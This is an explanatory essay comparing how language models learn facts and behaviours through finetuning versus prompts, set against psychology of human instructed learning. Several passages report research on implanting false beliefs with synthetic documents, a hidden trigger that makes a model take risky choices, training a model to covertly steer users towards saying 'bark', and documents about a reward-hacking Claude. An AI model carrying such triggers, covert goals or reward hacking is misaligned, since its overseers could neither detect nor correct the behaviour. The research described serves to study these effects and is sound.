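Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, looked for the two steps in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They estimated how much more likely the right answer would become if one small part of the original model had its finetuned weights. For questions like the one about John Doe's city, the weight changes that mattered were in the early and middle layers, where they affected processing at the person's name. Parts of the late layers, working at the end of the prompt, then derived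 the language from the city, and they could do this with their original weights.

When the new fact had to come second, the changes that mattered were in the late layers instead. For example, the model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. It must get from the temple to Tokyo before it can use the new fact. When Feng and colleagues finetuned only the early layers, the model could use a new fact as the first step but not as the second. Finetuning only the late layers had the opposite effect. The prompt-time account predicts this pattern, whereas a direct link from the temple to John Doe would not require it.

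They also transplanted weight changes between models, which made a model draw a different, counterfactual conclusion from its new facts. This too suggests the model stores a fact separately from the means of drawing conclusions from it. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* likewise describes two routes by which models retrieve a finetuned fact, one at the name and the other at the last token before the answer.

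Models have to learn this ability, and the order of their training text matters. In further experiments, models failed to draw conclusions from new facts if every fact of that kind had come after its consequences in earlier training. Feng and colleagues think a model learns to draw a conclusion by reading the consequences of facts it already knows.

Combining two new facts is much harder. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, about invented couples. A model might learn that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models answered well when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though their training had included immediate answers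 to the same question about 450 other couples.

Neither account explains this failure on its own. A model that worked out consequences during training would have linked Russ to Showing before anyone asked. A model that looked up both facts when prompted should also have succeeded, unless it had stored the second fact in too early a layer. Balesni and colleagues tested this possibility by training the first fact into lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones, but the model still failed.

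The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same document or the same prompt, or when one of them came from pretraining. For example, a model that learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the language's creator. The step from Tokyo to Japanese also used knowledge from pretraining. So models can look up facts in sequence, but a fact from finetuning seems to combine much more easily with one from pretraining than with another from finetuning. This may be why GPT-3 could answer in German as Latent's assistant but failed at almost every other task that required joining two finetuned facts.

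### A constant push towards a concept

A model can sometimes generalise without looking anything up. For example, researchers can add a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to a model's activations whatever the text is about. Adding a vector that represents caution can make the model more cautious on every subject.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that finetuning can amount to the same thing. They trained Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. These matrices could add something different at every token. The researchers compared what the matrices added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In three of the four tasks they studied, the additions nearly all lay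 along a single line.

Next, they trained a single vector from scratch, without LoRA. In the same three tasks, it worked at least as well as the finetuning.

| Task | What the model trained on | What it then had to do | Did one vector work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Choices that were always risky, or always safe | Identify itself as risky or safe | Yes |
| Hidden trigger | Risky choices only when the prompt contained a trigger | Report that it had a trigger | No, and neither did LoRA |
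| Locations | Distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities | Name the city and answer questions about it | Yes, when added at the code name |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a code name | Describe the function | Yes, when added at the code name |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in many tasks, so a push towards one of these concepts changes both the model's choices and what it reports about itself. They checked which tokens the vector for safe choices made most likely, and found "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in other languages, but also "clarinet". The vectors for locations and functions had no such obvious meaning.

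In all four tasks, the model learns from particular choices, measurements or results, and most of the tests ask it for a description. Pangolin required the model to go from a description to a behaviour, which the researchers did not test. They found the vectors by finetuning one layer at a time, which may favour simple solutions. For locations and functions, finetuning every layer produced almost no generalisation.

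One constant vector could still explain some effects of descriptions. Documents about a Claude that hacks its reward might push a model slightly towards seeking reward in every situation. But one constant vector could not make seven chatbots behave in seven different ways. The model would need a different vector for each name, as in the tasks with code names. A vector that moves the model towards German whenever "Pangolin" appears is much like an association, because it doesn't distinguish between Pangolin speaking German and merely liking it.

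Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about documents in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned false claims from synthetic documents. For each one, they ran 10,000 unrelated texts through the model before and after finetuning and compared the activations at the first few tokens. The average difference contained information about the subject of the training. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained on false claims about baking, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with instructions for baking a cake.

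GPT-5 identified the general subject of the training in 91% of the models using these differences and at most five questions per model. Without the differences, it identified the subject in only 39%, even with 50 questions. So training on documents leaves a constant bias towards their subject, which remains active when the subject is irrelevant.

That bias doesn't seem to be why models accept the claims. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one ordinary web text for every ten documents, the bias shrank considerably, but two of the three small models they tested still mostly accepted the false claims. The third accepted them less. The bias is probably a side effect of training on a single subject. If every document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always giving baking text a higher probability, but this doesn't make 450°F more likely than 350°F.

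### Why would Raul code in Java?

Huang and colleagues' models predicted that Raul codes in Java because other people in France do. The researchers used a one-layer network to show how the same mechanism could produce both this mistake and sensible inferences. They trained the network on facts about 80 people in 20 groups of four, where everyone in a group lived in the same city and spoke the same language. The training data included everyone's city but the language of only one person in each group. They then tested whether the network could supply the languages of the other 60 people.

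The network in effect contains a table with a score for each combination of person and answer. In one version, training adjusted the scores directly. In the other, the table was the product of two smaller matrices of weights, called the output and value matrices, and training adjusted those. Real language models also keep these matrices separate. Both versions can represent the same tables, and both learned the training facts perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices could supply the missing languages.

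A table for two people shows why.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in France | 1 | 1 |
| Codes in Java | 1 | ? |

This kind of training moves towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the training facts. If the training adjusts the table directly, Raul's empty cell stays at 0, because the sum is then 3, and a 1 there would raise it to 4.

With separate matrices, each cell is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. If all four numbers are 1, the three known cells are correct, the empty cell also becomes 1, and the sum of the squares is 4. To keep the empty cell at 0, every row and column needs a second number, and the smallest possible sum of squares rises to 2√5, or about 4.47. So Raul codes in Java in the solution with the smaller weights.

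(In mathematical terms, training the table directly minimises its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Training the two matrices minimises the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.)

For the full task, Huang and colleagues proved how far the right answer's score must exceed that of any wrong one:

Margin ≥ min(√(m₁ / m₂), 1)

Here m₁ is the number of people in each group whose language the network read, and m₂ is the number whose language it has to infer. When m₁ is 1 and m₂ is 3, the margin is at least √(1/3), or about 0.58, compared with at least 1 for the facts in the training data. If training adjusts the table directly, the right language has no advantage over the wrong ones. The formula doesn't depend on whether the city is a reason to speak the language, and one example per group is enough for the network to infer the language of the others.

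This is a clear case of training-time inference, because the network's weights connect Raul to Java before anyone asks about him. The inference is also associative, since the network cannot represent why the two facts go together. But the proof covers only one layer and assumes that the network always gives the same attention to the person and the question. Feng and colleagues showed that larger models can also look up one fact after another, so these models may well do both.

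In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied a similar effect in eleven larger models. They taught the models about a fictional novel in which each place has an animal as its emblem. The emblem is a crab for places in Europe and a zebra for places in Asia, for example, but the training text never mentioned continents. A model that learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab could often give the same answer for Munich, which was not in the text.

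The models did this much better for some relations than for others. The best predictor of how well they did was how accurately a simple linear classifier could identify the answer, such as the continent, from the original model's activations at the name. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each model. It was still at least 0.70 after the researchers controlled for how well the model could state the answer, how common the names were and how many examples it had seen.

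The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. A model that gave Munich a zebra was treating Munich as if it were in Asia. Such mistakes matched the classifier's top answers more often than they matched the answers the original model gave when asked directly. If models recalled that Munich is in Europe and reasoned from that statement, their ability to state it should have mattered most. It seems more likely that training linked the crab to something that the activations for European places have in common.

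### Can a model infer an order?

Whether a is smaller than c depends on their order, so an association between them is not enough to determine it. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, tested this with invented tokens. Each token enters a model as a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers gave each new token a random embedding and trained only those numbers, so anything the model learned about the tokens had to be in their embeddings.

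They first trained Llama 3 8B on a chain of comparisons, such as a < b and b < c, and then asked about pairs further apart, such as whether a < c. The model was right at least 97% of the time. But when they asked about neighbouring pairs in reverse, such as whether b < a, it was right only 1% of the time. It had learned to accept every comparison, so its correct answers about the distant pairs were not evidence of reasoning.

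Shaki and colleagues then added false comparisons to the training. Accuracy fell to 61% for tokens two steps apart, where guessing would give 50%, but reached 90% for tokens eight or nine steps apart. If the model were working through the chain when prompted, distant pairs should have been harder, because they require more steps.

The embeddings suggest an explanation. Averaged over ten training runs, they lay in order along a curve, much as the embeddings of ordinary numbers do in Llama. If each token's position on such a curve is slightly uncertain, neighbouring tokens are easier to confuse than distant ones. People also compare numbers faster and more accurately when the numbers are far apart. The published version, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, concludes that the main reasoning happens during training.

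An ordered set of positions contains more information than associations do, because it determines which of two tokens is smaller. But it is weaker evidence of transitive inference, which means inferring a < c from a < b and b < c, because the added comparisons included pairs at every distance, in reverse order. A model that had learned that e is not smaller than b could work out that b is smaller than e without using the tokens between them.

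Llama also did little better than chance at chains of equalities, with 57% correct for two steps and 45% for four. It may therefore have fitted the new tokens into a structure it already had for numbers, without learning a rule that works for other relations.

Putting the statements in the prompt did not help Llama with the order. It got only 37% to 39% of the distant comparisons right when it had to answer immediately. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) found that small networks could infer the order of distant pairs if they had learned neighbouring pairs through their weights. Networks trained to use neighbouring pairs from the prompt mostly learned to match and copy, unless their training also included distant pairs.

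### Do implanted claims behave like real knowledge?

Slocum and colleagues tested this with 24 false claims, some plausible and others absurd. They compared training on synthetic documents with two other ways of giving a model the same claims. One was a persuasive prompt, and the other was editing particular weights to change the model's answer about a specific subject, for example so that it gave 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake.

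To test the editing method, the researchers split each false account into single sentences and edited each one into the model. The model often learned one part of the account but failed to use it in other tasks. Documents and prompts worked much better. For example, a model that had learned from documents that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This suggests that documents produce more than a collection of separate links, although the editing method may simply have worked badly.

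Researchers told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should rely on common sense and first principles. Models trained on documents hardly changed their answers, while prompted models often gave up the false claim. The same thing happened when another model argued against the claim over four turns, and the models trained on documents often argued back with supporting details from the false account. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, researchers used documents to train a model to treat any facts listed in its prompt as true, but it also backed down when challenged repeatedly.

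More reasoning did not help either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning. This reasoning sometimes included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the model's final output was still 450°F.

Resistance to argument is an ambiguous sign of belief. A model should defend a claim it has good reason to accept, but on the traditional view, argument also fails to change associations. The supporting details are better evidence of belief, because a mere association between cakes and 450°F would not produce them. Absurd claims were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

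The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell true general-knowledge statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. After the model was trained on documents, the classifier usually labeled the false claim true and the correct alternative false, except when the claim was absurd. But it did much the same when the claim was only in the prompt, and prompted models often gave up their claims under pressure. The classifier may therefore detect what a model is currently treating as true, whether or not the model would defend it.

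A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 20 false claims and 20 true ones. The researchers searched the model's activations for a single direction that separated true claims from false ones, including claims they had not used to find it. The direction they found identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, which were all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

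The model may not reject a claim even if the classifier can detect it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the classifier seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. For the most plausible claims, the test suggests that a model represents what it learned from documents much as it represents facts from pretraining. The test can't show whether either kind of knowledge consists of propositions.

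## Is training a model on a description like telling a person?

Phelps's volunteers heard that a shock might follow a blue square, and they began to sweat when the square appeared. The largest model in the experiment with ships' crews was trained on 190 million tokens about the Charter before it usually followed the rules. Someone reading eight hours a day would need about three years to read that much, but the amount of text may not be the most important difference.

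A person who hears a warning understands it, decides whether to believe the speaker and may think about what it means for her. When the square appears, she can usually still remember what the experimenter told her. Finetuning doesn't require any of this. A model can become very good at predicting the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" without ever answering in German.

Putting an instruction in a prompt seems closer to telling a person than finetuning does. The model reads the instruction once, can act on it immediately and can take account of where it came from. However, the instruction stays in the prompt while the model answers, as though the volunteers had kept a card with the warning on it. The weights also don't change, so the model retains nothing once the conversation ends. Since instructed learning is a lasting change, the model has not, strictly, learned anything. A finetuned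 model does retain what it was trained on but often can't use it freely, whereas a person can use what they are told at once and also retain it.

Finetuning may be more like growing up among people who constantly say that dogs are dangerous than like being told once. It may also resemble the effect that remains after someone forgets being told. To study a comparable case in people, psychologists would have to test those who still fear a cue but no longer remember the warning. Some children's attitudes to unfamiliar animals lasted for six months after they heard stories about them, but the children may have remembered the stories too.

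### The same facts by two routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through finetuning. They first confirmed the reversal curse with the same invented celebrities. The model answered nearly every reversed question correctly with the facts in its prompt but almost none after finetuning, because finetuning made it always prefer the names that had been answers in training.

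The gap was smaller when the facts used nonsense words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". The researchers suspect that these words interfere with a model's reasoning over a long prompt.

They also tested syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The finetuned model did better than chance at saying how troff and yomp were related, but the prompted model did much better overall. The finetuned model could also get some of these right by following a verbal pattern, since "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" lead naturally to "All X include Z". That pattern gives wrong answers for most kinds of syllogism, for instance when "some" replaces "all".

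Finetuning was more successful when the facts supported one another. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced their names and properties with nonsense words, and wrote short articles about them. The finetuned model now answered some reversed questions correctly. Along with the equivalent of "birds include eagles", its training text might include the fact that eagles have wings, which is further evidence that eagles are birds. The prompted model still did better, but it had hardly any advantage on categories with only one fact in the articles. These results come from one model that is now old, though other researchers have found the reversal curse in many others.

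Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by having a model read the facts in a prompt and write down what followed from them, then adding these inferences to the finetuning text. The finetuned model did about as well as the prompted one, and in many cases better. A person who hears a warning may similarly think through what it implies before she has to act on it. Ordinary finetuning leaves out this step during learning, and some of its weakness comes from that omission rather than from storing information in weights.

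Memory for particular events may explain another part of the difference. In experiments that began in the 1920s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they ran to whichever they needed. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models mostly lack this ability to store information that has no present use and apply it to a new task later. A model's weights mainly capture what helps with the task it is training on. An animal may also be able to recall the original experience and use it for a new purpose, an ability that seems to depend partly on the hippocampus.

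To test this, the researchers gave models a memory system that put the relevant training text back into the prompt. The models then did better on many of the tasks that require such learning. The system always found the right text, so the experiment shows how useful such a memory could be, but not how well a realistic one would work. A person in a fear experiment already has a memory she can use this way. If someone asks her which square is safe, she can recall the sentence she heard and work out the answer.

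### Can a model learn from one instruction?

Models may need thousands of texts partly because they have not been taught to act on what they read in training. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model this first. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on the code of 100 short functions with worked examples of each. They then trained it on the code of 100 new functions without examples and asked it to work out what the new functions would return.

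The model got 37% of the answers right. Either stage of training alone produced little or no success, so reading the code was not enough. With the preparation, a single instruction taught the model about as much as up to 100 examples of the same function, even though it met the instruction only five times. (The model that learned from examples had the same preparation, so the comparison is fair.)

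That is much more than the descriptions of the Charter were worth. Code leaves less room for interpretation than ordinary English, and it worked better than an English description of the same function. The preparation probably mattered too. People in an experiment have years of experience of warnings that turned out to be true, whereas a model that has only predicted text may have had little reason to connect a description with its own behaviour. So the need for huge amounts of text is not a fixed difference between models and people. But even after the preparation, models followed an instruction from training less reliably than one in the prompt.

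### How much should a model trust a description?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models give a description in the prompt the weight it deserves. They showed each model a few numbers scattered around a hidden average, with a standard deviation of 60, and asked it to predict the next number. Some prompts also described where the average was likely to be. If a description places the average within a standard deviation of 10, it is as precise as (60/10)², or 36, examples. The ideal prediction combines the two sources:

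Prediction = (c × m + n × ȳ) / (c + n)

Here c is the number of examples the description is worth, m is the average the description gives, n is the number of examples in the prompt and ȳ is their average. Suppose the description gives an average of 510 and four examples average 550. If c is 36, the best prediction is 514. If the description is vaguer, with a standard deviation of 30, c is 4 and the best prediction is 530.

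Without reasoning, the five models that could answer that way gained less than a third of what they should have from the precise description. With reasoning, four of the six models tested predicted almost as well as the formula.

The researchers then told three of the models that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong. An ideal learner would now treat it as worth only about five examples, and would rely on it less if the examples contradicted it. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal learner when they used reasoning, but without reasoning the description helped them only about as much as one example would.

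A prompted model can therefore weigh a doubtful description against evidence much as a careful person would, at least when it can reason first and is told the risk in the prompt. Small networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained from scratch discounted descriptions more crudely. If one description in ten had been irrelevant during training, they kept discounting by about that much, even when every test description was relevant.

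### Do descriptions and examples feed the same store?

Single-process theory implies that people keep what they are told and what they experience in a common store. If models do the same, they should be able to act on a description, as GPT-3 sometimes did with Pangolin, and to describe a behaviour they have learned only from examples.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, tested whether a model can describe behavior it has learned from examples. They finetuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in which it always took the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of $100 instead of a guaranteed $50. The training text did not include words such as "risk". When the researchers asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it usually answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless". A copy trained on the safer options always answered "cautious".

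The models could also use this information in other tasks. When a prompt stated that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French, the model trained on risky choices was more likely to explain photosynthesis in German.

This is good evidence that examples and descriptions affect something in common, but what they affect need not be a proposition. In research on steering vectors, a single constant vector towards caution changed both a model's choices and its description of itself. The trait also seemed to spread by association, because the risk-seeking model tended to describe a user's friend Lucy as risk-seeking too. It almost stopped doing so when the researchers added examples of other people making ordinary choices.

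Another of their experiments is harder to explain by a general push. They trained GPT-4o on conversations in which it steered the user towards saying "bark" without using the word itself. Afterwards it could usually pick out its secret word from a list of 100. It also rated "The user said 'bark'" as closer to its goals than "The user never said 'bark'", so it was not just responding to the word. But the "never" was in the question, not the training text, so this doesn't show that a model can learn from a denial.

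A model trained to pursue one word as itself and another as an invented character called Quanta-Lingua kept the two words separate. But it could not name Quanta-Lingua when asked which systems like to discuss that character's word, which is the same one-way recall as in the reversal curse.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could infer a chatbot's name from its behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing each of three chatbots: Pangolin; Albatross, which gave wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which used words beginning with vowels. They then put sample replies into a conversation as though the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

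GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies, and at least 84% of the time after at least one reply in German. The high starting rate makes this result less impressive. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's style made it less likely to give the name Axolotl. A smaller model showed no sign of the ability.

Training on the descriptions did help GPT-4o learn from later examples. Imran and colleagues trained it in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. By the fourth round, half the words in its own replies began with vowels. A copy that had not been trained on the descriptions needed all seven rounds to reach that level. A common store for what the model learns from descriptions and from examples would explain this, but the descriptions might also have simply made the model familiar with the idea of choosing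 words by their first letter.

Evidence from inside models suggests that the two kinds of information share some machinery but not all of it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, gave models the same task in two ways. A prompt might contain examples, such as Japan followed by Tokyo, or an instruction to name each country's capital. The researchers looked for the 20 attention heads that contributed most in each case. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another.)

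In the four main models they compared, the two sets of 20 important heads shared only four to seven heads. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is greater than expected by chance, but most of the important heads differed. Adding the activity of both sets to a model usually helped it more than adding the activity of either set alone, although for some models doubling the activity of one set worked about as well.

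The experiment only partly tests the idea of a common store. It concerns how a model works out from its prompt which task to do, whereas single-process theory is about what a learner retains. Instructions and examples could also reach the same store by different routes, much as people hear a warning but feel a shock.

### People, prompted models and finetuned models

The table compares the three cases on six criteria that matter for the argument from instructed learning.

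| Criterion | People | Prompted models | Finetuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response without examples | Yes, including sweating and startle | Yes | Sometimes, usually after many rewordings or special preparation |
| Sensitivity to how things are related | Yes, though mere co-occurrence can also have an effect | Yes, including in reverse | Partly, and often in only one direction |
| Sensitivity to denial | Usually, with lapses when distracted | Often, but some models overlook "not" | Weak, and warnings often fail |
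| Revision by one statement | Often immediate | Often, when told to doubt a claim | Rare when the statement is in the prompt; no evidence for a single statement in training |
| Inference to unstated cases | Yes, as when people work out which cue caused a shock | Yes, with some failures | Partly, but poor at joining two new facts |
| Combination with experience | Yes, a warning and a scare can add up | Close to ideal for most models with reasoning, poor without it | Yes, but a few examples can outweigh many descriptions |

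Prompted models resemble people on most rows but don't retain what they were told. Finetuned models retain it, but their results vary most on the rows that best distinguish a proposition from a link.

Cook and colleagues provide the best evidence that finetuned models can combine the two kinds of information. They taught GPT-4o to use ciphers that replace each letter with one further along the alphabet. Some shifts appeared more often than others in the examples, and a model trained only on the examples did worse with the less common shifts. Training on the cipher's code reduced this bias, and combining the code with the examples worked best.

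The missing evidence about revision matters because people's sudden reversals are among the strongest reasons to think they use propositions. If training a model on one corrective sentence changed a claim and everything that depended on it, a slowly weakening link would not explain the change well. Cook and colleagues showed that preparation can make a single new instruction effective, but they did not test whether such an instruction could overturn an old one.

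### Does a change of mind reveal a proposition?

Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, proposes that we can tell what form a piece of knowledge takes by seeing what changes it. An association should weaken only when one of the linked things keeps appearing without the other, or when something disliked keeps appearing with something pleasant (or the reverse). If an argument changes the knowledge directly, it is not an association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of knowledge that does not respond to argument. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will feel sick when she smells it again, even if she learns that poison in the dish made her vomit.

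Mandelbaum applies this test to implicit bias, the kind of prejudice that indirect measures are supposed to detect. In a 2005 experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, people learned bad things about a stranger, then learned that he disliked a second stranger. On an indirect measure, they came to like the second stranger. If they had only added up associations, the second stranger should have seemed worse, because he had appeared with a disliked person and with the idea of dislike. Suppressing those bad associations would have left people only neutral towards him. The result makes sense if they reasoned that an enemy's enemy is a friend.

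He also cites a 2009 study in which Briñol and colleagues gave people strong or weak arguments for hiring more African American professors. Both versions mentioned such professors equally often, but people who read the strong arguments showed less bias on an Implicit Association Test. This evidence is less convincing because the strong arguments also described better things, such as smaller classes and better teaching, while the weak ones were about the university looking trendy. An associative theorist could say that the more attractive ideas produced a stronger positive link.

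One new fact can also reverse an indirect attitude. In experiments that Mann and Ferguson published in 2015, people read about a man who had broken into a building and apparently ransacked it. Their attitude towards him changed from negative to positive as soon as they learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire.

These results show that reasoning can change quick reactions, but they don't establish that people store the conclusion as a proposition. Someone might work out that the man is a hero, think of him warmly, and so form a positive link. Mandelbaum's criterion gives the strongest evidence of a stored proposition when a change is too immediate or too selective for a new link to explain.

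The criterion is difficult to apply to a finetuned model, because an argument in the prompt may change the model's answer without changing what it learned in training. A fairer test would be to train the model on the argument as well, then check whether it drops both the claim and the conclusions that depended on it.

The way a model is built and trained doesn't settle the question either, since weighted connections can hold propositions and gradual learning can produce them. The model's behaviour alone may not settle it.

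Even for people, there are possible explanations besides propositions and associations. Nanay (2021) argues in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery* that implicit bias depends instead on perceptual processing that the senses do not directly trigger. And an associative theory with enough links could reproduce any finite set of answers.

Imran and colleagues give two explanations of how GPT-4o might have identified Pangolin. It could have inferred from the replies that it was a chatbot that answers in German, then recalled that this chatbot is Pangolin. Or training could have placed the name and the description close together among its internal representations, so that German replies activated both.

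Other questions could help to distinguish these explanations. For example, researchers could ask which of the chatbots would not have written the German replies. A model that could reason from the descriptions should name Albatross or Axolotl, while a model that had only linked German with Pangolin would still tend to name Pangolin, which would be wrong.
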